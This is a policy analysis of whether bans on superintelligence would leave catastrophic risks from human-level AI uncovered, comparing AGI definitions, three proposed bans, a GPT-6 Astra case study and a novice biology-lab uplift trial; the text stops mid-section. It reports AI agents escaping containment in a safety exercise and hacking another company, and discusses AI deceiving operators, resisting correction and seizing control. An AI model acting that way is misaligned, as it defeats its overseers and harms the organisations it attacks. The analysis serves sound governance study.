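# Catastrophic risks from human-level AI that a ban on superintelligence would not cover

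## What counts as human-level AI and what counts as superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures, describes superintelligence as artificial intelligence (AI) that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a permanent ban and renewed his call to pause advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

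A superintelligence-only ban prohibits superintelligence but sets no limit on less capable general AI systems. It would leave a great many systems lawful, including some very strong ones. How much catastrophic risk those systems would still pose is an open question. Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of essential systems, or a lasting loss of human or democratic control.

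Much of the public debate uses another term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a person. Writers differ so much on what qualifies that a narrower term helps. Human-level general AI means AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work but doesn't outperform everyone at essentially all of it. It may well be superhuman at some tasks.

### Breadth and depth

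The phrase "human-level" conflates how many things a system can do with how well it does them. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates them, calling the range of tasks "generality" and the quality of the work "performance". AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, beats the world's top scientists at that task, so it has superhuman performance but almost no generality. The ChatGPT of 2023 could attempt nearly anything but did most of it no better than an unskilled person.

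| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow example | General system at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Paid human crowds working through a website |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Competent AGI |
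| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | Expert AGI |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | Artificial superintelligence |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general rating requires a system to meet the level's minimum on most tasks, not all, so a system that is superhuman at a few tasks can still be rated a Competent AGI.

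Human-level general AI covers a wide range, from Level 2 to Level 4. A system at the top of that range writes software better than 99 in 100 programmers, reads contracts better than 99 in 100 lawyers, and does about as well in most other cognitive work. A ban on superintelligence alone would not cover that system.

Some definitions of superintelligence would exempt even more systems from a ban. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, puts AGI at roughly the level of the median human and superintelligence far above any individual. To count as superintelligence, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The paper acknowledges that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, which would fall between the two definitions, would arguably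 be a form of superintelligence too. If a legislature banned only systems that met the paper's threshold, a machine better than any single person at everything could still be legal.

### Why the line is hard to draw

Part of the difficulty is the word "human". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that it gives no fixed reference point, because people differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. Each research group picks its own standard. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice hardly matters for a task like writing a shopping list, but for diagnosing a rare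 disease it determines whether an AI is compared with a typical doctor or a typical school-leaver.

Tools further complicate the comparison with human performance because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, people can do more as technology improves. In the extreme case, humanity could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for help. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare AI with humans using 2010 technology. A law that refers to "all humans" without specifying which tools they may use leaves that question to a court.

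Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks an AI must be able to do to count as human-level. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people's abilities are also uneven. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) divide generality into several levels by the breadth of tasks an agent masters, rather than classing agents as either narrow or general.

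AI systems are better at some tasks than others, a pattern researchers call "jagged". If they were about equally good at everything, defining human-level AI and superintelligence would be a manageable drafting problem.

Because AI abilities are uneven, informed people can disagree widely about whether a model is AGI. One example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models at a given time). When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model", and added that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an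 eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

The results give some support to both Brockman and Walsh. By OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of carrying out tasks on a computer, at roughly 40 minutes a task. That beats its predecessor but is well short of full marks, and plenty of office workers could do computer tasks such as filling in forms. Also in 2026, AI constructed a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Genewein and colleagues list that result in a revised version of their paper, along with an AI run that found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and few human experts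 could do either.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a wider comparison, which estimates the abilities of several AI systems across eight dimensions. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest. Planning actions, reasoning about means and ends, and object permanence (knowing that a thing still exists when it is out of sight) were among the weakest. The best performers were two models from the Gemini 3 family, which Google launched in November 2025, so the scores are dated. But the order of strengths was largely the same across systems, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to one company's models.

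Particular gaps between AI and human abilities can close very fast. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people solve without instructions. People scored 100%. Six months later Brockman declared the test "saturated", meaning that it could no longer be used to distinguish between strong systems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, still declined to call Astra AGI. A legal threshold based on a list of things that AI cannot do would probably need to be revised as AI improves.

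Helen Toner's October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives reasons to think the unevenness in AI's abilities may last. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and much worse for things like business strategy. Many jobs also depend on knowledge that is hard to give a model, such as which document is out of date and whom to call. Toner says AI may eventually outperform people at most or all things, and that it may be very disruptive well before then.

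If Toner is right, the words "essentially all" in the definition of superintelligence matter a lot. A system could surpass every living person at chemistry, hacking and persuasion, but arguably never count as superintelligence because it remained poor at running a university's grants office.

### "Human-level" as a proxy for danger

This matters for safety because danger need not rise in step with general ability. A harmful act requires a particular set of abilities, while general parity with people requires nearly all the abilities people have. A system can therefore do the harm before it reaches parity, unless the act depends on the last abilities it acquires. If it never acquires some human abilities, it can do the harm without ever reaching parity. On this view, "human-level" is only a proxy for the thresholds that matter, and a worse one the more uneven a system's abilities are.

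Machines also don't have to do a job the way people do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, won by searching an enormous number of positions, without anything like a grandmaster's intuition. An AI's weakness at a skill people need for a job is therefore reassuring only if the AI can't do the job another way.

Morris and colleagues also warn that a system may be dangerous if it learns a great deal of chemical engineering before it learns to reason well about ethics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, compares eight definitions of AGI and concludes that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI under any of them. It notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already tie their safety rules to specific dangerous capabilities rather than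 to general intelligence. For example, Axios reported that OpenAI gave Astra the company's first "critical" rating for cybersecurity. The rating means that Astra can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and OpenAI did not need to decide whether Astra was AGI to assign it.

General ability may still be a reasonable proxy for some dangers. An AI would need to be good at many things at once to deceive its operators, resist correction and hold on to power against organized opposition. Morris and colleagues expect concerns about human extinction to arise mostly at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, and think that below the Expert level the risks come more from what people do with AI. This supports a ban on superintelligence as a guard against the most extreme outcomes. It gives weaker support to a ban on superintelligence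 alone, because the Exceptional level is still below superintelligence.

So the argument shows that some catastrophes could come early, but not that any particular one will, since that depends on what the harm requires.

### Three routes to harm below the line

The most direct route to catastrophe is a system with a single dangerous skill. It might be unremarkable at most work but very good at helping someone culture a pathogen or break into a power company's network. The usual measure of this help is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with only the internet and other ordinary resources. A system can give a novice a great deal of uplift while knowing less than the best specialist, because the novice would otherwise have only those ordinary resources. The danger lasts longer with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because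 its maker cannot recall it.

Another route is to run many copies of one capable system, as many as the developer's computers allow. Genewein and colleagues stress that the copies are exact down to their memories, and that the operator can start, halt and resume them at will. A company cannot do this with human employees. The copies that matter most are AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with tools over many steps, with little human direction. Axios reported that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, in an incident disclosed in July 2026. This was also a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend.

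Copies also complicate the definitions. Genewein and colleagues allow that one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building either AGI or superintelligence, sets its baseline for superintelligence at a large number of AGIs, each more capable than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed. A ban that counted such a group as superintelligence could forbid the group but permit each AI in it, while a ban that assessed models one at a time would not cover the group.

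The slowest route is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation over years of wide use. This requires no sudden takeover, and no single system needs to do anything alarming. Price and adoption drive it more than new abilities do. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even if the best models stopped improving.

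Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when society measurably changes. A dangerous skill can matter as soon as one laboratory has it, but gradual disempowerment depends on deployment, which may take decades. In American factories, productivity gains from electricity lagged its adoption by 20 to 40 years. AI products can spread quickly, however, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users in two months.

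### Three questions for each hazard

Whether a superintelligence-only ban leaves a serious gap depends on the hazard, and three questions help to decide it.

An existing system that can do all or most of the dangerous part of a task under realistic conditions is good evidence that the harm does not require superintelligence. A plausible story about a future system is weaker evidence. It also matters whether the harm requires superintelligence or would only be made worse by it, since a more capable system would make nearly any harm worse.

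A ban on superintelligence could also cover some human-level systems, depending on how it defines and detects what it forbids. Many AI rules set thresholds, such as 10^25, for training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues consider these thresholds attractive because officials can observe compute comparatively easily, but crude because the same amount of compute can produce quite different abilities. A low enough threshold would cover some human-level systems along with any superintelligence, but might still miss a small model with one dangerous skill.

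Another instrument may cover a risk that a ban on superintelligence does not. An instrument is any law, treaty, technical standard, company commitment or public measure that could reduce a risk. The ban does not have to prevent every AI catastrophe, just as a ban on nuclear tests does not have to prevent chemical attacks. If screening by DNA suppliers or a duty to test models before release would deal with a hazard, it matters little that the ban does not cover it, provided that the other measure exists and someone enforces it.

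## Three proposed bans and the AI systems each would allow

A petition, a draft treaty and a bill in the US Congress, all from 2025 or 2026, would each ban superintelligence. They differ mostly in what else they forbid. The petition would ban only superintelligence, while the treaty and the bill would also stop or restrict a good deal of weaker AI, very probably including some products already on sale.

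### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute announced the *Statement on Superintelligence* in a press release, *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The statement calls for a ban on superintelligence work until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

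The ban ends only if both conditions hold, so either scientists or the public could keep it in place. The first condition requires agreement that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, not just that somebody could. If researchers found a safe method but didn't trust the companies to use it, the ban would presumably stay. The Statement doesn't specify who measures the consensus, how much dissent is acceptable, or whether the public is one country's or the world's.

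The preamble defines superintelligence while describing what many leading AI companies aim to build in the coming decade. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the passage. Each qualifier narrows the definition. "All humans" includes the best specialist in each field, "essentially all" excludes a system with a few large gaps, and "significantly" arguably excludes a system that beats everyone at everything by a small margin.

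The Statement's preamble lists concerns about economic obsolescence, disempowerment, losses of freedom and civil liberties, national security risks and extinction. Its proposed ban is much narrower than this list. Mass unemployment and surveillance, for example, may not require a machine that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. A signatory might well want other laws to address those two problems, but the Statement doesn't propose any.

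The Statement's ban on "development" is ambiguous and could be read broadly, because a company whose declared goal is superintelligence might be said to develop it every time it trains a stronger model. On that reading, a human-level system built as a stepping stone would also be illegal. Most signatories probably did not intend this, since the press release is positive about what AI tools could do for people. Like most petitions, the Statement also sets no limit on training compute, creates no regulator and names no penalty, so a legislature that wanted to act on it would have to add these.

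### The draft international agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite the Statement and draft an agreement to show how such a prohibition could work in practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They describe superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, a bar about as high as the Statement's. But their ban also covers work that advances toward superintelligence, and it starts to apply far below that bar.

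The main tool is a pair of limits on training compute. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and would train under supervision. Training below 10^22 would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both models were near the frontier in 2025, though not at it, and both exceed the upper limit. Scher and colleagues call the limits best guesses and set them low on purpose, because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities and a limit that is too high could be fatal.

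Checking compliance depends on tracking computer chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized ones. A coalition led by the United States and China would find existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. The rules would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia data-center chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At an optimistic 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, they would take about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24 operations, but only about a week to reach the lower limit of 10^22. The chip rule would therefore do much less to prevent secret training runs just above the lower limit.

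Inspectors would check whether chips in the monitored facilities were training new models or only running existing ones. Supervised training runs could use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar technique would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues sound least happy about the research restrictions. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend it here because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take under 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train it with no supervision. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving on its own. A compute limit without research limits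 would therefore become less effective over time, and the authorities would have to monitor ever smaller machines, eventually perhaps home computers.

The draft would leave existing models in use and explicitly exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The halt could last decades. Possible conditions for ending it include years of success in alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. Governments could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Unlike the Statement, the draft does not list public support as a condition.

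This agreement would ban more than superintelligence. Its drafters want to halt progress before anyone builds AGI that can automate AI research, because such a system could lead to superintelligence too fast for anyone to react. They acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist. In September 2026 President Donald Trump repeated at the United Nations his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

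### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. The bill's definition seems to have changed by one important word between those dates.

The early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Three news accounts of the later text leave out "match". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press story by Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, has "exceeds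 human cognitive ability", and Roll Call has "exceeds human cognition across domains". All three are unlikely to have dropped the word by accident, so the introduced bill very probably requires a system to exceed human abilities.

| Text | Whom the AI is compared with | Range of tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly better |
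| Draft international agreement | Humans | All cognitive tasks | Substantially smarter |
| Sanders–Casar bill, early summary | Human performance | A broad range | Equal or better |
| Sanders–Casar bill as introduced, in Stan's account | Human performance | Most | Better |

With "match", the ban would have covered human-level general AI almost by definition. With "exceed", its coverage depends on whose performance counts as human. A system that beats 90% of professionals in most fields is illegal if the standard is a typical skilled adult, but lawful if it is the best person in each field. Even by the second standard, the bill is stricter than the Statement, because "most" tasks is a much lower threshold than "essentially all".

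Under the bill's second test, any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity would be illegal, even if it were very bad at most office work. The early summary counted overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example. Nobody can test for such an ability directly, so a regulator would have to infer it from tests of its parts, such as hacking, persuasion and long-range planning. It is also unclear whether the bill would cover a system that could do most of the work but needed human accomplices for the rest.

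The bill's ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" probably matters more than either definition. The term means any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A system with even one would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside the company that made it. The first trait listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

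Accounts differ on how strictly the bill treats self-modification. Stan describes it as a warning sign for the authorities to watch, while Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, describes a flat ban. Reason's account is more convincing because the magazine quotes the statutory definition and Casar himself pointed out the ban on precursor traits to reporters.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20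 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

The sponsors present the legislation as holding the companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay work if their models advanced beyond their safeguards, but that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up.

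As an American statute, the bill also couldn't bind developers in China or other countries, though it would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Casar told reporters that concerns of this sort lead some people, including some in the tech industry, to oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

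Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how that would work, Casar pointed to the September bill.

### GPT-6 Astra under the three texts

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test case, since the company's president thinks it may be AGI and others think it plainly isn't.

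The Statement would allow Astra, which still fails some ordinary computer tasks. To count as superintelligence, it would have to beat every human at essentially everything. The word "development" leaves some doubt. If OpenAI built Astra on the way to superintelligence, a very strict reader could call the training run part of the forbidden project.

The draft agreement would almost certainly have forbidden Astra's training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a smaller model from the year before, already used about five times the permitted compute, and Astra is very unlikely to have used less than a fifth as much. It is less clear whether people could keep using Astra. The draft preserves access to current AI, but its drafters had the systems of 2025 in mind. They also warn that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control its use as well as limit training.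 OpenAI has rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, so a treaty commission might reasonably decide that it had already passed the point at which the drafters wanted to stop.

The Sanders–Casar bill's two definitions don't make clear whether it would ban Astra. Under the early wording, a prosecutor could have quoted OpenAI's president on AGI as evidence that Astra *matches* people. The word "exceeds" gives the company a defense, at least until a court decides which people Astra must exceed. Nobody has shown that Astra could disempower humanity.

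The abilities behind Astra's "critical" rating, however, are very close to the hacking trait on the bill's precursor list. Reason points out that the sponsors, in the press release accompanying the bill, said today's models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". By that account, Astra has at least two forbidden traits, and the ban would apply to any system with one.

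It is uncertain what would happen to Astra then. Under the early summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and only superintelligence would be destroyed, so OpenAI might be able to keep a weakened Astra. The 10^25 pause would probably apply too, although a model can come close to that threshold without reaching it, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B did at half the figure. Reports describe a pause on development, so it's not clear that the pause would take a finished product off the market.

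The two stricter texts would allow different systems. The draft agreement would allow a small model with one dangerous skill if its training compute stayed under the limits and its developers used approved methods. The bill would forbid that model at any size if the skill were on its list. The draft agreement would forbid training gpt-oss-120B again, but the bill would allow it if the model had none of the listed traits.

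### The case for banning only superintelligence

Supporters of a narrow line have a serious argument about irreversibility, which Scher and colleagues put well even though they want a much broader halt. They list economic disruption, war, cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and police-state surveillance as the dangers of AI as a tool. These may lead to "unprecedented catastrophes", they write, but "humanity can probably survive them". A misaligned superintelligence could take control permanently, leaving nobody able to correct the mistake. They grant that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology but call superintelligence "uniquely dangerous". On this view, ordinary regulation, with its trial and error, is tolerable for everything below the line but not for superintelligence.

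This is a good reason to deal with superintelligence first, but a weaker reason to stop there. Even if humanity would "probably survive," an enormous number of people could die, and some harms short of extinction, such as a dictatorship with tireless AI police, could be very hard to reverse. But a narrow ban doesn't prevent other laws, and its supporters needn't believe that weaker systems are safe.

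They can also point to the breadth of the Statement's signatories, whom the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, the two most-cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and well-known figures from the political left and right. The organizers' own polling, which thezvi reports, found 64% agreement with the Statement and 5% support for the status quo.

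People who disagree about copyright, jobs and military AI can all sign a text that mentions none of those issues. The Sanders–Casar bill has had more difficulty winning support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach" was necessary and did not endorse the ban. Some of the bill's support is for its narrow part, the ban on developing superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that such a ban "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future".

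None of this shows that a narrow law would keep the coalition together. Signing a one-sentence statement is easy, and the disagreements may well return once somebody has to write down thresholds and penalties.

The remaining argument for a narrow ban is that it gives up much less of AI's benefit. The Future of Life Institute holds that AI tools could bring about a "pro-human AI renaissance" and help with society's most pressing problems. A ban confined to superintelligence would still allow all of those tools, whereas Scher and colleagues list lost benefits first among the drawbacks of their plan. Casar seems to share this concern. He told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that the technology could lead to medical breakthroughs. How much more benefit a narrow ban preserves depends on whether the most valuable uses need general systems near the top of the human range or only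 specialized ones.

### Can anyone ban what nobody can define?

One objection to these bans is that superintelligence is too poorly defined to prohibit. Researchers disagree about which people to compare AI with, on which tasks, and with what tools. A criminal law must be more precise, because an engineer facing 20 years in prison is entitled to know beforehand what is forbidden. Ability tests also require an existing system, so a ban on building superintelligence that relied on them might detect a violation only after the superintelligence had been built.

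Reason magazine raises a similar objection to the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it, and the phrase "could lead to" might cover nearly any advance in AI. The magazine cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. It is unclear whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

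The best reply to the objection that superintelligence is too vague to ban is that legislators can name it in a law's statement of purpose and forbid something officials can measure, as the draft agreement does with training compute and chips. An inspector who counts 40 H100s in an unregistered warehouse can establish a violation without defining intelligence. The numerical limits can also change without a new treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons left the details of inspections to separate arrangements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Even a vague boundary has clear cases on either side. For example, a spelling checker is not a superintelligence under any of the definitions.

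This answers the objection by making the ban enforceable, but the ban would then cover more than superintelligence, which supporters of the narrow ban may not like. Compute is only a rough measure of ability, and the relationship between the two keeps changing. Scher and colleagues insist on stopping well short of the danger because nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear. So a limit that reliably prevents superintelligence must also forbid many systems that would never have come near it. A legislature could set the limit high enough to spare human-level systems, but then a more efficient training method might produce a superintelligence using less compute than the limit.

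Banning superintelligence and restricting human-level AI therefore differ less in practice than on paper. A government that seriously tried to ban only superintelligence would probably also restrict many less capable systems, though based on how developers trained them rather than what harm they could do.

### What enforcement might prevent along the way

Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned with misalignment, but they say their halt would also help against misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability. Some of these benefits are more plausible than others. They all depend on the halt's limits on chips and research, so a prohibition without such limits, like the Statement's, would bring none of them.

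Chip monitoring would probably help most against runaway agents. A large group of AI agents needs a lot of hardware, and if no unmonitored site had more than 16 H100s, escaped copies would struggle to gather much computing power unnoticed. Authorities would at least know where the big clusters were and could cut them off. But the draft's checks mainly distinguish training a model from running one, so agents that broke into another company's network from a lawful data center would look to an inspector like customers using a model.

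The draft's main benefit against biological weapons and cyberattacks is that, without stronger new models, the uplift available to a novice would grow more slowly and defenders would have time to patch software or improve the screening of DNA orders. But people could keep running the open-weight models they already have, and 16 H100s is a fair amount of hardware for that. A specialized biology model could also stay under the compute limits, and the exception for narrow AI covers only "safe" applications, so somebody would have to decide which applications qualify. The bill addresses weapons uplift more directly by making it illegal in itself. Its charter requirement applies only from 10^25 operations, though, and it's not obvious how the department would learn of a forbidden skill in a small model whose maker had no reason to apply for a charter.

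The effect on gradual disempowerment would be slower and less certain. Limits on research into better algorithms would remove one cause of falling AI prices, and companies that can't buy better models may keep some of their staff longer. But existing models would remain on sale, and firms are still finding uses for them, so employers could go on replacing people throughout the halt with systems that every party to the agreement considered safe. The halt might also worsen one hazard, because centralizing AI hardware and tracking researchers would give a state new means of abusing its power. Scher and colleagues concede this danger but argue that an unchecked race to superintelligence poses a greater one.

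## Trials of AI help with biology and the risk of biological weapons

A pathogen that spreads from person to person is one of the few weapons a small group could use to cause mass death. Until recently, most of the evidence that AI might help somebody make one came from written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But written tests don't measure whether a beginner can do the laboratory work, which involves handling living cells and tiny volumes of liquid, and where an unnoticed mistake can ruin weeks of work.

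### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025 the research organization Active Site ran the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with that practical work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, so the results reflect the models' abilities more than their makers' precautions.

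Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff taught them safety and how to use AI, but no biology. For each task they got a goal and an inventory of materials, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out the rest. Three of the five tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus) formed the core workflow, which models how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI.

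Only nine people finished all three core tasks. Four were from the group with AI (5.2% of that group), and five were from the group with only the internet (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

AI seems to have helped more with single steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it. They chose that analysis after the main results were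 in, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

### What a null result can rule out

Nine successes are very few to base a conclusion on. For the core workflow, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances of success by about three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

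Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, far higher than the rates they observed. They calculate that, at the observed rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

The trial rules out a very large effect from those models on those users. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that about 21 people in the AI group (27%) would finish the core workflow, but four did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* expresses only some confidence that there was no large effect.

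The danger implied by a laboratory result is harder to estimate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a later trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They presumably expected most attempts to fail for other reasons.

The trial's design could make the risk look larger or smaller than it is. Participants had a working laboratory and a stocked inventory, which an attacker would have to acquire, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. A determined person might learn to use the tools better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

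The models were also out of date by the time the results came out. According to METR's account, written by a co-author of the trial, four new frontier models were released while it was running. The study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The co-author would like to see such trials every six months, with quicker tests in between.

### Wrong advice from the models

Some people took the result as proof that beginners fail because they lack practical skill, which no chatbot can supply. Others thought the 2025 models weren't good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to settle this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by going through the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. Their team came from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group.

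They concentrated on a part of the DNA task done entirely on a computer, in which the participant picks the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them. In the original analysis, nearly everyone in the AI group who got that far seemed to have managed it. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 56 had asked for the correct ones, but only 12 finished the DNA task, which made it look as if the failures happened during the lab work.

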